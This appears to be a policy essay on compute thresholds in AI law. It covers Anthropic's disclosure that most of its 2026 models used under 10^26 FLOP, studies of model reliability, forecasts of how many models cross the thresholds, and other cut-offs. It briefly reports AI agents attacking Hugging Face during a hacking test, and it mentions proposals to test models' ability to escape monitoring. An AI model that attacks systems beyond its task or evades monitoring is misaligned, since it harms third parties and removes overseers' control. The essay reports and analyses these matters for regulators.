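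Inference compute is a harder problem for the laws because none of them counts it. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on one attempt in ten, and a program can check each answer. Twenty independent attempts would then produce at least one correct solution 88 percent of the time, without further training. Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which extra inference compute lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. For early reasoning models, Epoch AI reports a measured gain on science and mathematics tests equivalent to about ten times more training compute. The top score among non-reasoning models on Epoch AI's index has risen by 6 points a year, less than half the overall rate.

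The evidence for compute as a proxy for capability comes from general tests, so it may miss specialised models. By Hooker's figures, the protein model xTrimoPGLM took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly 1/17 of the EU threshold. An MMLU-Pro score would not measure what such a model can do with proteins. These studies therefore can't show whether compute is a useful warning sign for biological models, or where a threshold for them should be.

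Even among general models, compute is a worse guide to particular skills than to average ability. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with hard mathematics problems, the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Erben and colleagues also say that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. This is a problem for the state laws, which define catastrophic risk by particular abilities, such as helping with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

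### Anthropic's disclosure

McCandlish disclosed in a post on X that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that even models at or near the frontier can fall below the American threshold. The models below that figure include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and some used considerably less, according to the post as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish clarified in a further post that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Radar Digital credits the original statement to Kaplan, whose article Anthropic published the same day.

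Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, so their doubts about compute carry some weight. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish now says that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains have come from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He still regards compute as an important foundation of AI development.

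According to a note quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

The disclosure doesn't say which models were below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, thinks the statement is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If these models did use that much, the state laws cover the best Claude models but miss some that are close behind. Otherwise, the laws miss the best ones too, and Transformer's claim that the most capable models have consistently been those with the most compute may no longer be true. Either way, a model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the EU threshold.

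McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a larger share of the rivals' models may be above 10^26. His statement could be consistent with the findings of Mertens and colleagues, whose data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. But it means that their strongest evidence for compute describes an earlier way of building models.

### Moving the threshold

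The simplest answer is to lower the threshold as training methods improve. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 has to drop to 10^24 in a little over four years to keep covering that ability. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the threshold has to reach 10^24 in two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds and warns that they cannot do so indefinitely. If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulating by compute would probably become infeasible.

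Cheaper computing is a reason to raise thresholds, but Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that raising a threshold to spare small companies also exempts smaller models that match earlier large ones. Proposals already conflict. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

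Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training runs, for example at a tenth of their size, and reviewing it twice a year. This suits a regulator who wants to see what the leading companies are building, but not one who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a relative threshold would rise at the same rate. If the compute needed for the dangerous ability fell to a third of its earlier level over the same year, a model that once had to reach the threshold to gain that ability would need only one-fifteenth of the new threshold.

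### Counting every stage of training

Counting compute beyond the main training run would catch some models that are more capable than their loss from that run suggests. Erben and colleagues would include all compute that directly updates the final model's parameters, as well as any that creates training material specific to the model in its current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting the search makes the total more than 500 times larger. Language models that learn from their own attempts at problems also raise the question of whether to count the compute used to create training material.

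The rule still leaves gaps. Under those two tests, a teacher model's earlier training would not count towards the model distilled from it. Developers could also skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 percent of the total, and the extra training that raised the small model's mathematics score by 23 points used about 2 percent. A fuller count would also not cover the Claude models McCandlish described, because his figure already includes the later stages.

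### Testing models as well

Using the threshold as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, resolves much of the uncertainty about models above it, since tests can correct a misleading compute figure. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful pre-screen that cannot regulate a model after training. The European Commission can individually designate capable models below the threshold, which Erben and colleagues cite as a reason the threshold need not be perfect.

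Regulators may be able to find such models by comparing performance with declared compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that do unusually well on this comparison, mainly to catch false declarations, but it would also identify unusually efficient models from honest developers. Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development goes further. It would combine tests of a finished model's capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring with a measure of how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. It would also give independent evaluators access to the company's internal processes.

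Capability tests measure a model's abilities more directly than compute does, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, so a regulator who waited for the results would have been too late to prevent the attack.

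## Tests of whether larger models are more reliable

Benchmark scores are averages, usually from one attempt at each task. People who depend on a system also need to know whether it will work the next time, and small failure rates add up quickly over a long task. If an AI agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single wrong step spoils the result, its chance of completing a 100-step task correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is about 90 percent. Two agents that score almost the same on a test of single steps can therefore perform very differently on long tasks.

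The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk and that the agent never repairs a mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the risk grows. In long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last, and agents that had gone wrong rarely recovered. Among open models, those with more parameters tended to be more accurate per step, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size accounted for about 13 percent of the variation.

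### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that scale can harm reliability, in the Nature paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, city geography, science questions and text editing, and worded each kind of request in 15 ways. They classified the answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses and replies that did not address the question.

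Zhou and colleagues found that larger and more heavily fine-tuned models gave more correct answers and were less affected by changes in wording. But they also declined to answer less often and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. Hypothetically, an older model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and decline 40, while its successor answers 60 correctly, gets 35 wrong and declines 5. The successor is more accurate but gives 15 more wrong answers. In a benefits office, a clerk would have handled the questions the older model declined, whereas the newer model's mistakes might go straight into a claimant's file. In the same study, people asked to check the models' answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions.

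The models also made mistakes on easy questions, so users could not find a range of tasks on which to trust them. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

The study is weaker evidence about compute than its title suggests. Nine of the BLOOM and LLaMA models came in both a raw and a fine-tuned version of the same size, which helps to separate the effects of scale and fine-tuning. Across the sample, the fine-tuned models declined to answer less often and gave more wrong answers. A developer that had trained a model never to be evasive could reverse some of this without changing the model's size. The models are also old, and among those with published compute figures, Llama 2 70B used the most, at 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the EU threshold. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including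 Llama 3.1 405B, which is above that threshold. The examples show that the faults persisted, but not how common they were.

### The Princeton measurements

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a Princeton group that includes Narayanan, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

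| Dimension | Test | Newer models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times under the same conditions | Little improvement | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, change data formats, make tools fail | Modest gains on rewording; most already cope with the rest | Generally better |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is, then compare with the result | Confidence matches success rates better, but separates successes from failures better on only one benchmark | Confidence generally matches success rates better |
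| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and grade the harm | Clearly fewer violations | Generally better |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and very small on GAIA. Agents often failed a task that they had completed on another run, and many that could handle a broken tool still had trouble with a reworded instruction.

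For each task, the researchers calculated the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then averaged the results. Two agents that each succeed 60 percent of the time would get the same benchmark score but could differ widely in consistency. If the first always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, it scores 1. If the second has a 60 percent chance of success on each task, it scores 0.2^2, or 0.04. An office could avoid the first agent's failures by not assigning it those 40 tasks, but it couldn't do this with the second.

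This formula may also help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. If a model's success rate on a hard task rises from 10 to 50 percent, its score falls from 0.64 to zero, although the model has become more useful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs, and both explanations may be true.

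The overall score probably understates progress for many users. It excludes safety, where the newest models clearly improved, because Rabanser and colleagues did not want a good average to hide rare disasters. A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, and another third on whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Those measures matter to auditors and accountants, but a passenger mostly wants the right refund. Most models were also already close to the maximum on handling tool failures and changed formats, so they had little room to improve. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective and that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do.

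In a submission on the security of AI agents, the Princeton University group went further and wrote that agents cannot tell when they are likely to fail, but its own measurements are more mixed. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better than older models' did, and on τ-bench their confidence also distinguished successes from failures better.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure because capability ensures it only in the limit of perfect accuracy. But high accuracy forces outcomes to become repeatable earlier than they imply, well before an agent is perfect. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time can score as low as 0.04 on consistency, but the lowest possible score rises to 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 percent. High accuracy still doesn't guarantee that the agent can handle a reworded request, or that its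 few remaining errors will be minor.

### Comparing sizes within a model family

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts for the models in the Princeton study, so "larger" can only mean higher in a company's range. Open models allow a cleaner comparison. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. The larger models were more accurate and changed their answers less when the wording changed. Reasoning at length before answering improved both accuracy and consistency, although many answers still changed. Alibaba trained the family on about 36 trillion tokens, so training the largest of the six took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

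This is compatible with the Princeton finding on consistency, because the Princeton group measured consistency by repeating identical requests. It counted performance on reworded requests as robustness, which also improved with size in its study.

Results for repeated identical requests are less clear. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) had models break the same prompts into their parts several times. In one family, the larger model's output was markedly less reproducible. Mistral's larger model gave slightly more reproducible output than its smaller one, but the difference could be due to chance. A third comparison was uninformative.

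*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash in three coding agents, with 52 runs of the larger model in each. The larger model did better on average, but the smaller one would have won 28 percent of comparisons based on a single run of each. The larger model returned a valid result in 144 of 156 runs and the smaller in 150 of 156, a difference small enough to be chance.

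Newer generations of models give the clearest signs of progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, with five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. When the models had a large budget of inference compute, the newer ones usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. This is evidence that the models improved over the ten months between the oldest and newest but, as with capability scores, the improvement need not come from training compute. Also, in half of the runs in the main experiment, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again, which a nurse or benefits clerk can seldom do.

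### Chatbots and voting rules

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested the default free models that six developers offered the public in June 2026. It asked about voter registration, identification, postal voting and similar matters in ten US states, in English and Spanish, and checked the answers mainly against official sources. Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 12 percent were wrong or outdated and another 16 percent were incomplete. The share that was both accurate and complete ranged from 61 percent for Meta's Muse Spark to 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across all six models, the share was 71 percent in English and 55 percent in Spanish.

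Some of the errors had little to do with a model's ability. Arizona gives voters five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot, but every model except Google's gave the old deadline of five business days in at least one language. So many models made this mistake that the current rule is probably hard to find online, and a larger model would have the same trouble. But the choice of model mattered a great deal in Ohio and North Carolina, where the best model gave full and accurate answers more than 80 percent of the time and the worst did so 30 percent of the time or less. Search mattered too, since only about a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete.

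The wording of a question can also hide a fault. Utah's postal ballots have a field for four digits of an identification number, but officials can count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check, but only 4 of 36 did when they asked three broader questions about postal voting. A benchmark of direct questions would have given an 83 percent pass rate and missed the problem that most voters would encounter.

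De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the 12 percent figure is not a national error rate. They also asked each question only once in each language, and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the public apps. They do not report the models' training compute, so their results can't show whether compute explains the differences in accuracy. A compute threshold that covered all six would put a model that was fully accurate 61 percent of the time in the same class as one that was fully accurate 89 percent of the time.

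There is also evidence that chatbots are getting better at such questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9 percent of answers from Google AI and 8.2 percent from ChatGPT in autumn 2025, but no errors from either in early 2026. The fall is encouraging, but it partly reflects a change in what the test measured. The second round covered three states instead of six, and at least 79 of its 402 responses were bare lists of links, which contain few factual claims to get wrong. ChatGPT also left out candidates in 89 percent of its answers about who was running for governor.

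Other tests have produced much higher error rates. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported in 2024 that a majority of testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. A Forum AI study, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections. Tests published or carried out in the first half of 2026 gave error rates of 0, 12 and 36 percent. Differences this large must come partly from the questions and the grading, so comparing the results of different tests cannot measure progress since 2024.

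### Whether size justifies a presumption

On average, larger models answer more questions correctly, handle reworded questions better and tend to state their confidence more accurately. There is no comparable evidence that they succeed more consistently when a task is repeated, beyond what their higher accuracy would produce. The benefit of scale varies too much between tasks for a single estimate, and fine-tuning, search and language can affect reliability as much as scale does. None of these studies compares models just above and just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so they provide no evidence that reliability changes at either legal threshold.

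Among language models, training compute is therefore probably correlated with ordinary faults, but weakly and mostly negatively. The critics' third premise, that compute does not track such faults, is slightly wrong, but in a way that helps their case. If larger models usually make fewer errors on a given task, a compute threshold would tend to single out the more reliable models, not the faulty ones a regulator is looking for. Zhou and colleagues' results are a reason not to trust those larger models too far, since a fluent wrong answer can be harder to catch than a refusal.

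A hospital choosing between two language models of the same generation for the same task could reasonably expect the larger one to make fewer mistakes, but not assume that it was safe enough to use or safer than a simple scoring formula. These studies all compare language models with one another, and none compares a frontier model with a logistic regression doing the same job. A regulator likewise has no basis to assume that a model above a compute threshold is riskier or safer in a particular use.

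Rabanser and colleagues would set reliability requirements according to how much an agent does without human review. An agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does, so whether a model meets the requirements could depend on where it is used.

### What laboratory tests leave out

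Severe errors may be too rare for a laboratory test to find. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The Princeton group ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. Even if an agent made no severe error in 130 independent runs, its true rate of such errors could be about 2 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 runs without a severe error.

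A system can also score well on reliability while making a systematic mistake. Michigan's wage-averaging rule gave the same result every time, so it would have scored perfectly on consistency even though it led to fraud accusations against thousands of people. A laboratory test would have revealed the fault only if its tasks had included people who worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest.

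Staff also affect how many errors reach claimants. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and caseworkers catch four-fifths of the errors, so that 2 percent of cases still go wrong. If a better model is wrong in only 4 percent of cases, but caseworkers trust it more and catch only half of the errors, the result is still 2 percent. A test of the model alone would show a large improvement, even though claimants would face as many errors as before.

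A hospital can learn more by running a model on its own patients' records, hiding the output from staff and comparing it with what happened to the patients. This test would reveal problems with local data, and the hospital could repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model. The test wouldn't show how doctors and nurses behave once they can see the output. To learn that, the hospital would need to compare outcomes in similar wards with and without the system.

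## Counts of the models a threshold catches, and other proposed cut-offs

Testing a model properly takes staff and time, so legislators need to know how many models a compute threshold will cover. The number grows every year because developers keep training larger models while the threshold stays fixed.

### How 10^26 became the American figure

The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* lists Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among those who recommended that figure. It was about twice the training compute of the largest model of the time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses data that put Google's Gemini Ultra, announced a few weeks after the order, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold therefore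 excluded existing general-purpose models and would first apply to the next generation.

Training compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest run should have reached 10^26 FLOP by the middle of 2024, but no model did so until xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, about eight months later. The largest 2024 model in the same data, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used less training compute than Gemini Ultra. Forecasts of how many models will cross the thresholds depend on similar trends.

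### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assign 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Then they divide this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

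The size of the largest model is uncertain, so its share of a year's training compute varies from about 5 to 50 percent across 1,000 runs of the calculation. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year and the range that contains 90 percent of the runs.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
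| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models to have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The first figure is slightly above Kumar and Manning's median if "by 2027" means the start of that year, but near the bottom of their range if it means the end. To grow from 30 to 200 in three years, the total would have to nearly double every year.

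Erben and colleagues' forecasts span a much wider range, from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The low end was already too low, since Epoch AI had counted about 30 such models in April 2025. An office that planned for 25 models and received 2,007 would need 80 times as many staff, so the range is little help in setting a budget.

The forecasts are hard to check against late 2026 because developers seldom disclose training compute. Kumar and Manning's method reproduces the counts from 2020 to 2023, but they fitted it to data that included those years. For the end of 2024, it gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI found 24. The 2024 comparison is a better test, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to its actual value.

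A rough extrapolation also supports their figure for 2026. Epoch AI found six new models above 10^25 in the two months before its April 2025 count. If developers had kept releasing three a month, the total would have reached about 90 by December 2026, within the forecast range of 51 to 119.

The forecast for 10^26 is less certain. The leading models of late 2026 took roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That fits the forecast of up to five models above that level. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26. Unless its rivals trained many more large models, the number above 10^26 is probably in the lower part of the forecast range of 12 to 38. Kumar and Manning also assume that the number of large training runs will grow as the stock of chips grows. If developers use a larger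 share of the chips to answer queries or run experiments, the number will grow more slowly.

These counts also don't translate directly into legal workload. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that a Chinese company trained and offered only in China. Companies that modify someone else's large model might have duties too, which would raise the number. Epoch AI's list includes only models that are expensive, widely used, highly cited or otherwise notable, so the medians are probably too low. But a developer with ten covered models may need only one safety framework, so a regulator would deal with far fewer companies than models.

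### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A threshold tied to the largest model would catch a roughly steady number of new models each year. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest model to date, with 90 percent ranges running from 6 to 35. The medians are close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues think the EU should focus on.

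These figures count new models each year, whereas the totals in the table are cumulative. Subtracting the 2027 medians from those for 2028 gives about 48 new models above 10^25 and 34 above 10^26 in 2028, compared with 15 within a factor of ten of the largest. The fixed thresholds would bring in two or three times as many new models that year. Comparing 165 with 15 gives a ratio of eleven because the 165 includes models from earlier years. Those older models would still create some work if their developers had to keep reporting incidents.

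If leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute would be 10^26, the same as the American figure. If that compute grew fivefold each year, the relative threshold would reach 5 × 10^26 in a year and 2.5 × 10^27 in two, while the American figure would stay at 10^26.

Developers would find a moving threshold harder to plan around. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it. If a company announced a training run of 10^28 FLOP, for example, the threshold would rise to 10^27, which might exempt every rival's model and the company's own smaller ones. Basing the threshold on the trend across several developers would reduce this problem. Regulators could also help developers plan by publishing the range they expect future thresholds to fall in.

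A threshold that rises over time can also stop covering last year's models, even though a model that can help with a cyberattack doesn't lose that ability when somebody trains a bigger one. Erben and colleagues reply that an older model's risk may still fall as society adapts, partly because people can use newer models for defence. That may be true of software flaws that companies can patch, but it is less convincing for biological weapons, where new defences can take years to build. A fixed threshold avoids the problem for large models but continues to cover old, inefficient ones that no longer stand out.

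### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By October a bill that Anthropic wrote was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

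According to EconoTimes, Sacks said on 30 November that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models and that well-funded laboratories could afford compliance more easily than smaller firms. Anthropic argues that a 10^26 threshold misses powerful models, including most of the models Anthropic itself released in 2026.

Sacks has a point about thresholds based on compute alone. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $7 million. If hardware has improved at the rate they cite, that cost will fall to about $3 million by the end of 2026, which many start-ups could afford. But a start-up with little revenue and a $20 million research budget would not meet the second test in the June proposal, so it would have no duties under it. If the bill in Congress has weaker company tests, or none, his objection is much stronger.

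His word "eventually" matters because Anthropic would adjust the $500 million figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. As training gets cheaper and established software companies earn more from AI, more of them will pass both tests. Most of these would be substantial businesses, though, and Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

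How much it matters whether a threshold covers a model depends on the duties that follow. California's law mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic's framework would add outside evaluators and a risk report every six months, and it sets out ways for a government to block or deter unsafe models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants limits on how fast AI companies can use their models to build better ones. A threshold that is reasonable for requiring incident reports could be much too low for rules like these.

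Outside evaluators are also scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people. If there were 300, that would be about 12 people for each of the 24 models that Kumar and Manning expected above 10^26 by the end of 2026, or about four for each of the 77 models above 10^25. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit requirements can encourage low-quality audits in bulk. If that happened, a threshold that covers harmless models could also weaken the checks on dangerous ones.

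### What moving the threshold changes

An invented example illustrates the effect of lowering a legal threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Suppose 80 models are above 10^25, and 25 of those are also above 10^26. Ten of the 80 could contribute to a catastrophe, seven above 10^26 and three between the two thresholds. There are also 1,000 small systems that screen job applicants, detect benefit fraud or predict illness, and 50 of them do serious harm through ordinary faults.

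| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Rises from 7 to 10 | Missed cases fall from 53 to 50 |
| Harmless | Swept-in cases rise from 18 to 70 | Falls from 1,002 to 950 |

Lowering the threshold catches three more dangerous models and 52 more harmless ones. If compliance costs $1 million a model, covering the harmless ones costs $52 million, or about $17 million for each additional dangerous model. That would be worth paying if the rules reduced each dangerous model's chance of causing $1 billion in damage by more than about 1.7 percentage points. If heavier duties cost $10 million a model, the reduction would have to exceed about 17 percentage points.

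The example depends most on how many dangerous models lie between the two figures. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some very capable models fall in that range, while Sacks assumes that most models there are well behind the leaders. Both could be right, because a tenfold range of compute can include both efficient new models and mediocre older ones. A legislature could find out more by requiring only notification at 10^25 and testing a sample of the reported models.

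Neither threshold covers the 50 faulty small systems. Their training compute, like that of the systems in the case studies, is so far below 10^25 that even a threshold a thousand times lower would exclude them, and no workable threshold would be low enough to include them.

### Company size and research spending

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor asked for a report on how the state should govern generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts cut-offs into four kinds, according to whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact. It compares when each quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The report advises against using training compute alone but accepts that it may work as an initial filter, which is a more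 moderate position than rejecting compute thresholds outright. Among the critics, Deborah Raji helped write the report and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a draft.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would solve a problem that the 2026 incidents exposed, because a developer above a spending limit would have duties for all its models, including unreleased ones and efficient ones trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If such a rule required incident reports, the developer would have to report an attack by its model on Hugging Face or anyone else, however little compute the model had used.

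A measure of company size has to suit the industry. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures such as the number of employees, because a fairly small company can build an influential model. They cite DeepSeek, and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by some conventional measures. A general measure could also cover a huge retailer only experimenting with AI. Measuring spending on AI development avoids some of these errors. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as the Reason Foundation describes it, would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of compute.

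Such a rule could still miss a small company that distilled a powerful model cheaply. It would also do little to address the reliability-focused critics' objections. Epic Systems is a large company, so a simple revenue test would cover it, but a test of spending on frontier AI probably would not. The Michigan benefits agency and the Dutch probation organisations aren't AI developers.

### Users and people affected

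A cut-off based on reach would cover models that many people or businesses depend on. Bommasani and colleagues consider this promising because reach is closer than compute to the harm that widespread use can cause. But a model has no users until its developer releases it, so a reach cut-off comes too late for rules about training. The developer of an openly downloadable model also may not know who is using it. The EU can already take reach into account when it designates individual models.

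A threshold based on user numbers would probably cover the chatbots that state attorneys general have sued over, but it would do little to catch the systems in the case studies. Michigan's fraud software had essentially one customer, a state agency, although its findings affected tens of thousands of people. OxRec's users were the staff of three organisations.

A better measure for such systems is the number of people about whom they help make important decisions. A cut-off of 10,000 people a year would have covered the Michigan software, OxRec, Epic's first sepsis model and the health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. Outsiders could often check the figure, since a hospital or benefits agency knows roughly how many people it deals with.

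Even this count would exclude a police department that ran 500 face searches a year, although one false match can put someone in jail for months. The law could count all searches by a vendor's customers together, but the seriousness of an arrest is a better reason to regulate the searches than their number. Bommasani and colleagues similarly say that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, citing employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice. A cut-off that accounts for the type of use comes closest to answering the reliability-focused critics, because it is largely a use-context trigger.

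### Tested capability

Legislators could also regulate models that pass a test of some dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software. This would cover an efficient model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if it had the ability, and exempt an inefficient one trained with more if it did not. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train, and the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition that changes with the technology.

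Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. In September 2026, that would have meant a score above roughly 152 on Epoch AI's index, about 14 points below the top score. They acknowledge that changes in the pace of progress could greatly alter how many systems the definition covers. The definition could also miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one field and poor at everything else, so they suggest separate thresholds for particular risks.

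Capability tests require a finished model. They are also expensive, and compute can help regulators decide which of the many new models to test. A developer that wants its model to stay below a cut-off score has a reason not to test it thoroughly, so the results would be more trustworthy if outsiders ran the tests.

A test for dangerous abilities would not identify a bad sepsis model, which is harmful because of what it can't do. Bommasani and colleagues mention a different sort of test from American consumer law, the limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which applies to the hazard itself. A comparable rule for AI might set a maximum rate of missed sepsis cases or false fraud accusations. But Epic's updated sepsis model performed differently at different health systems, so regulators would have to test it where hospitals used it. They would first need a rule for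 deciding which uses to examine.

### Combining cut-offs

A rule that covers only models that meet both of two cut-offs covers fewer models than either cut-off alone, while a rule that covers models that meet either one covers more. Suppose a compute test misses 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10 percent of harmless ones, while a company test misses 20 percent and wrongly covers 20 percent. If their errors are independent, requiring both would miss 44 percent of dangerous models and wrongly cover 2 percent of harmless ones, while requiring either would miss 6 percent and wrongly cover 28 percent.

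| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models swept in |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and company size | 44 percent | 2 percent |
| Compute or company size | 6 percent | 28 percent |

Anthropic's June proposal joins its conditions with "and", so all of them must be met. Sacks's warning about small start-ups therefore does not fit it well, but a small company with a dangerous model would escape regulation. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for particular risks, and meeting any one of them would be enough. They also suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. This would reduce the number of harmless models that remained regulated, but it would not add any model that the cut-offs had missed.

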